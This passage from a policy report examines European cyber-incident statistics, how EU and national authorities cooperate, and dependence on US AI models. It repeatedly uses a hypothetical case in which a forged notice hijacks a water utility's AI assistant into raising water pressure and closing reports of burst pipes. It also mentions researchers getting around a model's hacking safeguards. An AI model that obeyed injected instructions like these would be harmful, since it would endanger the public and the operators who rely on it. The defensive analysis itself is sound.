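The method has changed at least once before. The edition before these two listed 11,079 incidents, and Hamlaoui (2026), in *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026*, says the total then fell to 4,875 because of a new method. Taken at face value, the three totals would mean that attacks on Europe more than halved and then almost doubled.

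The percentages in the two editions are also hard to compare. Phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access, accounted for 60% of intrusions in the earlier edition. The later edition's figure of 77.8% is a share only of social engineering, meaning attacks that rely on tricking people. The apparent share of intrusions that began with a software flaw rose from 21.3% to 60.4%, but Help Net Security points out that the agency could identify the method of entry in only 5.2% of unauthorised-access cases in 2025, or about 170 incidents. About 100 of these began with a software flaw, and the method of entry in the other 3,090 unauthorised-access cases is unknown.

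### More vulnerabilities, less time to fix them

Counts of vulnerabilities depend less on what victims choose to disclose than counts of attacks do. Software makers and researchers published more than 48,000 new vulnerabilities in 2025, 22% more than the year before, according to CursDeGuvernare. The increase does not necessarily mean that software got worse, because people can also find more flaws by looking harder.

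*ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, a note from July, describes this as likely to accelerate (ENISA, 2026). In its most striking example, a representative of an unnamed organisation said it used to receive a few hundred reports of possible vulnerabilities a year, about a hundred of which got a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. It had about 80 CVEs in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using tools built on frontier AI models, the number rose to about 500 a day.

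The first two figures show a sixfold increase at one organisation, which may not be typical. The third, 500 a day, cannot be taken at face value, because at that rate this organisation alone would match the 2025 total for all software in about three months. It more likely refers to raw findings, some of them duplicates or harmless, or to a short burst when the organisation first ran the tools on old code.

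Even unverified findings take time, because somebody has to check them. In January 2026 the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their programme for vulnerability reports because they could not keep up with the number of AI-written submissions. A large platform that pays for such reports also paused new submissions to one of its programmes. ENISA adds that, according to its industry contacts, the quality of AI-written reports has since improved considerably. That means fewer false alarms, but a true report takes more work than a false one because the maintainer has to write, test and release a fix.

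Operators then have to install the fix. The agency describes an "authority gap", in which the staff who must approve system changes cannot do so in the few minutes an automated attack may leave them. In its note, the agency considers letting software install fixes without approval, but an automatic update can bring a service down. A water company can accept that risk much more easily for its office computers than for its pumping stations. The agency mentions other ways to reduce the risk in older systems, such as monitoring, dividing up the network and replacing equipment in stages.

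### Figures that ENISA repeats

According to ENISA's note, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use by attackers has shrunk from years to months and now potentially to hours or minutes. The trend is credible and fits the study that Mayoral-Vilches cites. But the footnotes show that the precise figures come from other sources, some of them firms that sell protection against fast attacks.

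| Figure | Who produced it | Why it needs care |
|---|---|---|
| 8,257 incidents in 2025 | ENISA, mainly from open sources | Leaves out attacks that nobody disclosed |
| About 80 CVEs in one quarter, close to 500 a year later | One organisation, whose representative told ENISA | Unnamed and possibly untypical |
| Attackers can use a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure | Industry research, which ENISA takes from a news article | Describes what attackers can do, not what they usually do |
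| Median of 72 minutes from break-in to data theft | The same article | Depends on which break-ins the researchers saw |
| Time from discovery to use approaching zero | Zero Day Clock, a website | Covers only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited |
| In 75% of breaches, logs existed that should have raised the alarm | Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor | Based on the vendor's own investigations |
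| AI supported more than 80% of social engineering by early 2025 | Not ENISA, whose wording is "reportedly" | Worldwide, so not from ENISA's European incidents |

The last figure comes from WAM's report on the 2025 edition of the *Threat Landscape*. It is easy to mistake for a European statistic because it appears among the agency's own percentages.

Vendor figures can still be useful. NIS2 gives a water company 24 hours after noticing a break-in to send an early warning. If the 72-minute figure is roughly right, a company that notices at once but uses the full 24 hours will probably send its warning more than 22 hours after the theft has finished. The warning can still help other utilities, but it comes too late for the company's own customers. In the 75% of cases where the victims already had the evidence and nobody acted on it, acting on it would probably have cost less than buying new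 software.

### The threat level, skills and reasons to spend

In November 2026 the agency published its biennial report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union, which rates the threat level as "substantial". According to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), this means that attackers may target organisations directly or break in through recently discovered vulnerabilities, and that serious disruption is a realistic possibility for essential and important entities. The first such report gave the same rating, according to Global Security Mag's *EU's first ever report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union* (2024). Because the rating is so broad, it can stay the same for years even if the attacks change considerably.

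The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, reacted more strongly to recent models. Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector* reports that the board raised its own level from "elevated" to "severe" and warned a month later that frontier AI gives attackers a short-term advantage. The two bodies use different scales for different sectors, so they do not necessarily disagree.

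The November report also contains an index of how well prepared member states are, which averages 71.53 out of 100. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) gives the scores behind it, which vary widely. The national incident response teams (CSIRTs) score only 54.76 and differ a lot between countries. The highest score, 89.91, is for national policy on the supply chains of essential and important entities, where nearly all states declared themselves advanced. Yet the organisations said they were generally unprepared to manage supply-chain risks. Their unpreparedness matters more to the water company than the high policy score, because its AI assistant comes through such a supply chain.

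The report finds a persistent shortage of security skills at a time when AI is changing what security work requires. It recommends training throughout people's careers and measures to attract and keep staff. The index scores are 73.59 for cybersecurity in higher education and 55.44 for primary and secondary schools, but they describe teaching and don't show how many posts are vacant or how many security staff understand AI systems. The shortage will probably matter more as more incidents are reported. The July note warns that several large incidents at once could exceed what a national authority can handle.

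In critical sectors, 70% of organisations named compliance with regulation as the main driver of their investment in cybersecurity, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*. This figure needs some caution, because managers can also use a new rule to justify spending they already wanted. It covers security spending in general, so it does not show how many of these organisations test their AI assistants or limit what those assistants can do.

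NIS2 gives operators a general duty to secure their networks, but the AI Act's specific requirement to withstand attacks on AI does not apply to critical infrastructure until December 2027. Many operators that spend mainly where the law requires may therefore wait until then to pay for tests against prompt injection. A survey on this subject would have to ask specific questions, such as whether the organisation keeps a list of its AI agents, what each may do, and whether any of them reads mail from strangers.

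### AI systems as targets

The *Threat Landscape* has no separate category for attacks on AI systems. ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* lists the five main categories: cybercrime, activities with links to a state, foreign manipulation of information, hacktivism, and vulnerabilities. Four of the five describe who attacks or why, so AI appears mainly as something that attackers use. Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* quotes the agency's finding that attackers used AI in 2025, "although often in a supporting role".

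The agency does recognise AI systems as targets. The 2025 edition described AI as a "new point of exposure" and found that attacks on the AI supply chain were rising, though WAM's report of this finding gives no figure. The 2026 edition explains that AI applications attract attackers because they may connect to sensitive files, passwords, browser sessions and programmers' tools. The July note also warns of attackers who arrive through a trusted software update or a compromised open-source component, bypassing the outer defences. LiteLLM's users were attacked this way in March 2026.

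These statistics capture attacks on the accounts and software around an AI model better than attacks on the model itself. An attack on the water company's assistant could be counted under any of several categories, or not at all. If a thief steals the token that opens the customer database, the case is unauthorised access, and an analyst has no particular reason to note that the token belonged to an AI product. If a poisoned model misbehaves months after training, the date of the attack is unclear. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant close all reports of burst pipes, nobody has broken in, flooded a server or demanded money. The company might record a software error, and the attack would not appear in the open sources on which the agency relies.

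The method of entry is unknown for most break-ins, so many attacks on AI could have gone unrecognised. Even if none of the 170 or so break-ins with a known method had begun with an AI system, and these were a random sample of all 3,260, the true share could still be as high as about 1.8% at the usual 95% confidence level, or nearly 60 break-ins in a year. They are probably not a random sample, because some methods leave clearer traces than others.

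To find out whether AI makes organisations less safe, an analyst would have to compare those that use it with those that don't, because a count of attacks on AI systems would not show this. In 2025, 34% of enterprises in electricity and other utilities used AI. If 34% of the utilities that suffered break-ins also used it, there would be no visible link between AI and break-ins. If the share were 60%, AI might be a weak point, or larger utilities might both use more AI and attract more attackers. The comparison would have to allow for size, and also for the quality of logs, because organisations with good logs discover more break-ins.

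Authorities could use the new reporting duties to get some of this information. NIS2 notifications could include whether an AI system was the target or the way in, what it had read beforehand and what it was allowed to do. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act would probably help less, because they cover vulnerabilities in products and a hosted model seems to fall outside that law. ENISA expects mandatory reporting and NIS2's wider coverage of organisations to increase the number of reports sharply, just as AI speeds up the attacks. Totals will therefore rise over the next few years even if attackers do nothing new, and the share of reports that involve an AI system will be a better guide than the number of such reports.

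## How national and European authorities work together

The water company reports its flood to an authority in its own country. If the forged notice that misled its AI assistant has also reached utilities in other countries, someone has to spot the connection, warn the others and decide what to do. European law divides these jobs between national governments and EU bodies, and several incidents in 2025 and 2026 tested this division.

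### What the treaties leave to each state

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU can still regulate cybersecurity because insecure products and networks disturb its single market, and it used that power to adopt NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

The boundary is hard to apply to an actual attack, because the authorities may not know on the first day who was responsible. If a blackmailer burst the water mains, the flood is a matter for the police and the NIS2 supervisor, but if a foreign intelligence service did it, the flood also concerns national security and the government may withhold what it knows. NIS2 doesn't oblige a state to pass on information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in cases about telecoms data, that a government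 cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but whether a particular document must be shared can still be disputed.

The European bodies are therefore mostly places where national officials meet.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRTs network | National incident response teams and CERT-EU | Exchanges technical details of attacks |
| EU-CyCLONe | National authorities that manage cyber crises, and in serious cases the Commission | Assesses the effects of a large attack and prepares decisions for ministers |
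| NIS Cooperation Group | Member states, the Commission and ENISA | Agrees guidance and assesses supply-chain risks; does not handle emergencies |
| ENISA | The EU's own agency, with a board drawn mainly from the states | Provides the secretariat for both networks, collects reports and organises exercises |
| Cybersecurity Reserve | Private security firms under contract | Sends specialists when a state asks for help |

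ENISA's *What is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve?* describes the Reserve as complementing states' own work. Its specialists help national authorities assist organisations in the sectors that NIS2 covers, so a water company, for example, cannot request their help directly. EU institutions can also use the Reserve.

In June 2025 ministers approved a revised "Blueprint", a plan that sets out who acts at the technical, operational and political levels in a major cyber crisis. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, which summarised a Politico report, the plan also calls for states to prepare for losing their normal communication channels. This is sensible, since an attack could hit a telecoms or cloud provider that the crisis managers use themselves.

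### One report on its way up

Suppose the assistant raised the pressure overnight and the water company finds the forged notice in its logs the next morning.

1. The company sends its 24-hour early warning and indicates whether it suspects an attack and whether the incident could affect other countries.
2. The CSIRT replies, if possible within another 24 hours, with a first assessment and with advice if the company wants it.
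3. If the incident concerns other states, the CSIRT or the state's designated contact office informs them and ENISA without undue delay.
4. In the CSIRTs network, technicians compare what they have. Here that would be the wording of the notice, the version of the assistant and the tools it could use.
5. If the disruption exceeds one state's capacity or has a significant impact in at least two, it counts as a large-scale incident. EU-CyCLONe then brings together the officials who manage crises in each state.
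6. A state that cannot cope can ask for specialists from the Reserve.
7. If ministers need to act together, the government that holds the rotating presidency of the EU Council decides whether to activate the EU's political crisis procedure.

Only the national authority, not ENISA or either network, can order the water company to switch off its assistant. The first step is the least reliable, because the company has to judge whether other countries are at risk without knowing who else uses the product. The integrator has the customer list but may not have heard about the flood.

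In September 2026 the European Court of Auditors, which examines how the EU spends its money, published an audit of this system. Its main criticism was that states share too little information. For example, in September 2025 a ransomware attack on a technology provider for the aviation industry disrupted airports in several cities, including London, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin. CNA's *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences, auditors say* reports that none of the affected states notified ENISA or the other members. No EU state has reported a large-scale incident since 2016, although the term officially covers any attack that affects at least two members.

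The auditors blame national security laws that restrict what authorities may share. These laws cannot be the whole explanation, because queues at four airports had already made the attack public. A more ordinary reason may be that each government saw a problem at its own airport, which the airport and the supplier were already handling, and had nothing to gain from declaring a European crisis.

The cooperation arrangements also have gaps. Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the auditors found no formal definition of how the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe work together, so moving from step 4 to step 5 depends on the people involved. A planned European alert system, meant to detect attacks through cross-border hubs, was not running at the time of the audit. Procurement delays had kept the two hubs that the auditors examined from starting, and the participants still lacked a common way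 of classifying incidents. Without one, two states can describe the same attack so differently that nobody connects the reports.

### Missing laws and different plans for AI

The 24-hour deadline in step 1 binds a company only once its state has written NIS2 into national law, which every state should have done by October 2024. In July 2026 the Commission took France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain to the EU Court of Justice for failing to do so, and in autumn 2026 Infobae reported that some states still hadn't finished. Until a state passes its law, older national rules apply, and these cover far fewer organisations.

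France and the Netherlands have two of the most active cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and both acted quickly in the cases below despite the missing law. Until the delayed law is in place, there is no duty to report, so the agencies don't receive the information they would have to pass on.

The states also differ in how they treat people who find security flaws. According to InfoCom, the number of states with a national policy on disclosing vulnerabilities rose from 7 to 17 between 2024 and 2026. In the other ten, a researcher who discovers how to hijack a town hall's AI assistant has no national procedure for reporting the flaw and may reasonably fear prosecution.

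Member states have no common approach to securing AI. Italy has gone furthest in concentrating responsibility in one agency. Its AI law of September 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, responsible for supervising AI systems, with powers to inspect and to fine, while a separate digital agency promotes AI and accredits the bodies that check it. France has put more effort into testing. In early 2025 it created INESIA, which brings together experts from the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria and two other public bodies to evaluate AI models. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, mainly writes technical guidance, and the government chose the regulator of telecoms and energy networks, rather than the BSI, as the main supervisor under the AI Act.

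The Italian arrangement suits an attack like the one on the water company, because the agency that hears about the flood can also demand the assistant's documentation. In Germany two authorities would have to cooperate. The drawback of the Italian arrangement is that firms may report less to an agency that fines them. The technical advice differs little between countries. In 2025 the BSI and ANSSI jointly published design principles for systems built on language models, recommending tight permissions and advising against letting such systems run without human oversight.

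### Refrigerators in France, then in at least nine other countries

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over the refrigeration controls of about 700 shops in France and raised the temperature. Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026) reports that the shops threw away tonnes of food and overheated units caused at least fifteen fires. The controllers were ordinary devices that maintenance firms could reach over the internet, and nothing suggests that they contained AI.

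The French agency published an alert on 12 October. According to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets*, it named the product families concerned, made by Danfoss and Copeland, and told operators to take the controls off the public internet and check temperatures and passwords. The Italian CSIRT had described the weaknesses by 13 October. French and German authorities warned that the attacks were probably continuing, and EU bodies coordinated an exchange of information, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*.

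Three weeks later, in the early hours of 2 November, another cyberattack warmed up supermarket freezers across Europe, setting some to 50 °C. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) lists nine affected countries: Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. Other reports add Germany and Romania or give totals of ten or twelve, depending on the date and on whether they include France. These differences fit ENISA's complaint in its November report, as summarised by InfoCom, that the EU still lacks a common, complete and timely picture of a crisis.

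The second wave was much smaller, affecting almost a hundred supermarkets according to the Financial Times, as cited in Il Giornale's *Hacker contro supermercati e ospedali, l’allarme in Italia*. The October warnings may have helped, though the attackers may also have spread their effort over more countries.

The failures between the two waves were mostly local. The Belgian refrigeration firm Sabcobel began securing its installations after the French attack but had not fixed about 10% of them by 2 November, and some of those were in shops the attackers hit, according to Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026). The Swedish chain ICA said that all 23 of its affected stores had connected their equipment outside its centrally managed network. The five affected Spar shops in Belgium belonged to independent shopkeepers with their own refrigeration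 systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

The warning crossed national borders within a day or two, but three weeks later it had still not reached every shopkeeper. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, concluded that authorities need to share information in time and coordinate better, according to Giornale di Brescia. He is probably right overall, but better coordination between national authorities would not have secured the remaining tenth of Sabcobel's installations.

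Many victims had no duty to report anything. NIS2 covers food production and wholesale, so an independent grocer usually falls outside it. Italy also requires organisations on a separate list, its national cybersecurity perimeter, to meet high standards, but the attackers hit firms outside it, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Cyberattacchi ai frigo, caccia ai colpevoli*. One of the first two Italian victims, a catering company in Tuscany, notified the authorities under the NIS rules. The national agency discovered the other, a frozen-food producer in Emilia, before the firm had formally reported anything, according to HeadTopics' *Cyberattacco supermercati*. The agency searches Italian networks itself, and in the first nine months of 2026 it identified almost 45,000 devices and services at risk.

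European bodies acted quickly once several states were affected. On 3 November the Commission held meetings with ENISA, Europol, EU-CyCLONe and national authorities, and on 4 November ENISA, the Commission and other bodies issued a joint notice. Meanwhile, Swedish officials were exchanging information directly with their Nordic counterparts. The October attack had done far more damage, but it was confined to one country, and the visible response came from France.

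### Who did it, and who may say so

On 9 November, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Iran, naming Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of the Revolutionary Guard, and asked for EU sanctions. According to Avvenire's *I cyberattacchi contro i frigoriferi?* (2026), the evidence included the unit's usual methods, the use of Persian and internet addresses that led to terminals in Iran. Iran denied the accusation.

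At the same G7 meeting in Paris, Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, said he was certain that those who attacked Italy were "pro-Russian" but did not know whether the government in Moscow was behind them, according to WLTV's *Cyberattacks on refrigeration*. France's accusation covers only the October attack on French territory, while Tajani was talking about attacks on Italy, so both ministers could be right.

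Two groups of Russian hacktivists claimed the attacks across Europe, but security researchers doubted their claims. According to Cybernews' *Iran or Russia?*, which cites a New York Times journalist, American intelligence agencies believed with "low confidence" that Iran was behind the French attack, and they saw Iran as the leading suspect elsewhere too. The head of the security firm Lupovis strongly suspected a Russian state-sponsored group. A spokesperson for the Belgian cybersecurity agency said that it might never be possible to identify the attacker, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that drew on Politico. As of late November, no authority had publicly attributed the attacks outside France.

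Governments treat attributing an attack as a political decision, which is one reason they make it nationally. In September Estonia blamed Russian intelligence for an arson attack on a defence firm. Germany had already blamed Russia for a drone attack on Leipzig Airport while its criminal investigation was still open. Italy left all possibilities open after a fire at a munitions factory. Il Foglio's *Russia’s hand in acts of sabotage across Europe* (2026) explains that Berlin expressly separated political attribution from a court's findings, and that Italy and some other countries consider it too risky to name a state.

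The EU's role begins after a national government has made an accusation. On 16 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, announced that new sanctions against Iran were in preparation, but she gave no date. All 27 member states have to agree, so a single government that is not persuaded by the French evidence, or has its own reasons to spare Iran, could block them.

An attack on an AI assistant would probably be harder to attribute. Persian was one of the clues in the French case, but anyone can have a language model write a hidden instruction in fluent Persian, Russian or Dutch. If the attacker only uploaded a document to a supplier portal, there may also be no malicious program or control server to examine.

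### One flaw everywhere, and one supplier for 200 authorities

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On the same day in August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported two flaws in it that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP's developers kept the reports secret while they prepared a fix. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned release, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

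For some hours, attackers could know about the flaws while nobody could repair them. *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Dutch and Finnish agencies took sites offline before the fix came out. The Dutch sites included DigiD, the system people use to log in to government services, and the website of the national cybersecurity centre. In France, the prefectures' sites went offline at ANSSI's request. Belgium's foreign ministry closed its sites although the country's cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026) reports that the EU's own response team advised anyone who could not patch at once to disconnect exposed applications from the internet. Each state decided for itself whether to follow this advice.

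The states didn't need to make the same decision. Whether it is worth closing a site for a day depends on what runs on the server, how fast its owner can install the fix and what people lose in the meantime. A national agency can find that out much faster than an office in Athens or Brussels. A common decision could easily have closed too many sites or too few. The useful European contribution would have been an early, confidential warning, so that administrators could plan for the release date.

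Website owners could install the PHP fix the day after the leak. If the flaw were in a hosted AI model, a national agency could tell public bodies to disconnect their assistants, but not how to repair them. A complete fix might never come, and the agency would have to decide when an assistant was safe enough to switch on again.

In 2025, a ransomware attack on a Swedish IT supplier disrupted the systems that around 200 municipalities and regional authorities used for reporting on personnel matters, according to Help Net Security, citing ENISA. Roughly two in three of Sweden's 290 municipalities and 21 regions were therefore affected through one company whose failure they could not work around, whatever the quality of their own defences. Sweden's law applying NIS2 only took effect in January 2026.

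All the victims and the supplier were in one country, so the Swedish authorities could handle the case without the European networks. An attack on a popular AI product would look more like the one on the airports' supplier, with a few victims in each of many countries, which would make it harder to notice. Two hundred municipalities that lose the same service on the same morning will learn from one another that they share a problem, but six water companies in six countries probably won't if all each one sees is its own AI assistant doing something odd.

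### What an exercise can test

On 10 and 11 June 2026, about 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe 2026, an ENISA exercise simulating an attack on railways and ports. The simulated attack stopped cargo, froze cross-border trains and exposed passengers' data, and participants had to coordinate at the technical, operational and political levels, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). The exercise was the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Blueprint and the first in the series in which states practised calling on the Reserve. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine also took part, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test* (2026).

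ENISA ran the exercise from Athens, but each state organised its own part. Lupa.cz's *Česko se zapojilo do největšího evropského cvičení kybernetických krizí* (2026) reports that the Czech coordinator was CSIRT.CZ, a team at the association that manages the country's internet domain. The railway company, the ministries and the national cybersecurity authority all took part. People who have already spoken during an exercise are more likely to contact each other later. Cybersecurity Italia's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) reports that, a few days after the exercise, the EU authorised Ukraine to request emergency support after serious cyber incidents.

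But everybody in an exercise already knows that there is a crisis. In the airports' case the failure came earlier, when no state notified the others, and in the refrigeration case it came later, when warnings did not reach every shop. A more revealing test would be to send participating utilities small, ambiguous malfunctions over several weeks to see whether anyone connected them. For an attack on AI, one of those malfunctions could be an assistant that closes a few repair orders for no apparent reason.

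### If the victim is a shared AI supplier

Suppose the forged notice reaches water companies in six countries, all using the same assistant, and the assistant follows it at one company in each country. Nobody can see the pattern until at least two of the six reports reach the same people. If each case has a 30% chance of reaching the CSIRTs network, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is about 58%. At 60% per case, it is about 96%. Doubling the share of cases that companies and CSIRTs pass on would therefore reduce the chance that the network misses the pattern from about 42% to about 4%.

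The 30% may even be too high. A company must first suspect an attack, and the malfunction may not be serious enough for NIS2 to require a report.

Any reports that the integrator files under the Cyber Resilience Act or the developer files under the AI Act would go through other channels, so the authorities could receive three separate reports of the same attack, describing it as a flood, a software flaw and a model incident. ENISA might connect the first two, but the third would go to the AI Office, and no rule clearly requires anyone to combine all three.

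Someone then has to contact the model's developer. The CSIRTs would hold the evidence, but the AI Office has the legal power. A utility in a small state would need its CSIRT to persuade the AI Office or find a contact at the developer through the network. Both seem feasible in a serious case. In the meantime, each national authority would decide whether its own utilities should disconnect, as the Dutch and Finnish authorities did in October.

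### How much power the EU should have

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the law that gives ENISA its mandate. The draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also covers security certificates for products and the security of technology supply chains. The Commission also proposed targeted changes to NIS2. According to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), a study by EuRepoC, whose researchers track cyber incidents in Europe, the package is meant to improve cooperation mainly by strengthening ENISA's operational role, so that the agency would take an active part in the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe.

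The last two years of voluntary sharing support giving ENISA an operational role. An attacker can use the same text against every customer of an AI product, while each national team sees only the cases in its own country. A large state can afford specialists in attacks on language models, but a small one may have nobody who has ever examined such a case, and it would make little sense for 27 states each to train their own. An operational ENISA could keep one group of specialists for all of them and give developers a single point of contact instead of 27.

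Opponents of a stronger ENISA can point out that the Court of Auditors found too many bodies as well as too little information, and that the Commission's situation centre already overlaps with ENISA in monitoring threats. Strengthening ENISA would not make it better informed if it still received no reports. An ordinary EU law also cannot remove the treaty's reservation for national security, so the laws that now stop ministries from sharing information would mostly remain.

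There are also good reasons for secrecy. Intelligence services often learn who is behind an attack from sources they would lose if the information leaked, or from foreign partners who forbid them to pass it on. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. France could accuse Iran a month after the attack partly because its own services did the work and its own ministers decided how much to reveal. The Swedes called their Nordic neighbours directly because they know and trust them, and a mandate for ENISA will not create such trust by itself.

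The member states are watching the plans closely. ENISA's management board has one member from each state and two from the Commission. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting (ENISA, 2026), the chair stressed that the Commission should involve the board in discussions about new tasks for the agency.

The disagreement seems smaller given what authorities would need to share after an attack on AI. To protect other utilities, a CSIRT needs the malicious text, the name and version of the product, and the tools the assistant could use. It doesn't need to know who sent the text or how an intelligence service found out. Under a duty to forward those technical details to all CSIRTs and ENISA within a day, the states would still decide on attribution, sanctions and whether to disconnect. The duty would also be stricter than today's rule, under which the national authority first judges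 whether the incident concerns anyone else.

Even technical details are sensitive, though. Attackers can use a text that hijacks a widely used assistant until the supplier has adjusted its product, and including that text in a warning to every CSIRT and the utilities they serve would give it to thousands of people. PHP's developers shared their secret with far fewer people, and it still leaked a day too early. A CSIRT could first send the others a description of the attack and the permissions to remove, and share the exact wording only with the supplier and the few teams that need it to search their logs.

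## How far European security depends on the rest of the world

If the CSIRTs shared every detail of the forged notice within a day, they could tell other water companies which permissions to remove. But only the model's developer, which is outside the EU, could change how the model reacts to such a notice. Foreign firms and governments also decide who may use the AI models that are best at finding software flaws. The US government pays, under a contract, for the system that security teams everywhere use to number those flaws.

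### A model that vanished on a Friday night

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time (11:21 pm in Brussels), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

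Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but the government did withdraw the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence.

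European customers probably lost little, because the models had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. An operator that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have been worse off. Its vendor would have had to connect the assistant to another model over a weekend, and instructions tuned to the old model might not have worked as well with the new one. The German digital industry association Bitkom said the episode showed how much Germany and Europe depend on the US for powerful models, according to *US-Sperre für KI-Software löst Sorgen in Digitalbranche aus* (2026).

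The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that Gray Swan's stronger attacker hijacked in the test of Fable 5.1. A dispute between an American company and its government may therefore have made some European customers' AI agents easier to hijack, although neither side intended that.

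A second supplier is the usual protection against losing the first, but it helps less if the same government can stop both. Suppose each of two American suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in Europe in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. If four of the five percentage points come from a US order that would cover both, the chance is about 4%. The June order applied only to Anthropic, so a customer with a contract at OpenAI could have switched. But OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

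A flaw in a widely used model can affect many states at once, as can the model's withdrawal. A repair can also reach many states at once, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did. Depending on a few foreign developers therefore exposes Europe to their mistakes, but it also gives small organisations repairs that they could not make themselves.

### Who was allowed to use Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but decided not to sell it because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, it wrote working exploits 181 times, compared with two for its predecessor, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could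 find and fix flaws before attackers did.

Europeans benefited from this indirectly, because the partners included Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, European users get the fix too. But none of the partners had a particular reason to examine software used almost entirely within one European country, such as the personnel system of 200 Swedish municipalities and regional authorities.

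European authorities had to wait for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April, Germany's BSI had spoken with the developers but had not been able to test the model, according to ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic*. The Commission said on 28 April that it had no access either. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed the Bank of England, while the European Central Bank called in the eurozone's banks without having received a comparable briefing. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups demanded access for ENISA. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

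Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but the agency did not get it for more than three months. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to negotiations over the type and scope of access, which the US order complicated. In June the two sides were also still discussing how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. When Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June, only certain US organisations received it, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about access for partners abroad.

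On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, had reported in July that ENISA and other European authorities already had access. He may have mistaken an offer of access for access itself, since Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official said in June that the agency had no active access. The September confirmation does not cover national agencies such as the BSI or France's ANSSI.

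ENISA's access was also incomplete, because it did not include Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either, according to Business Standard's unnamed source. Close relations with a developer therefore don't guarantee access to its next model.

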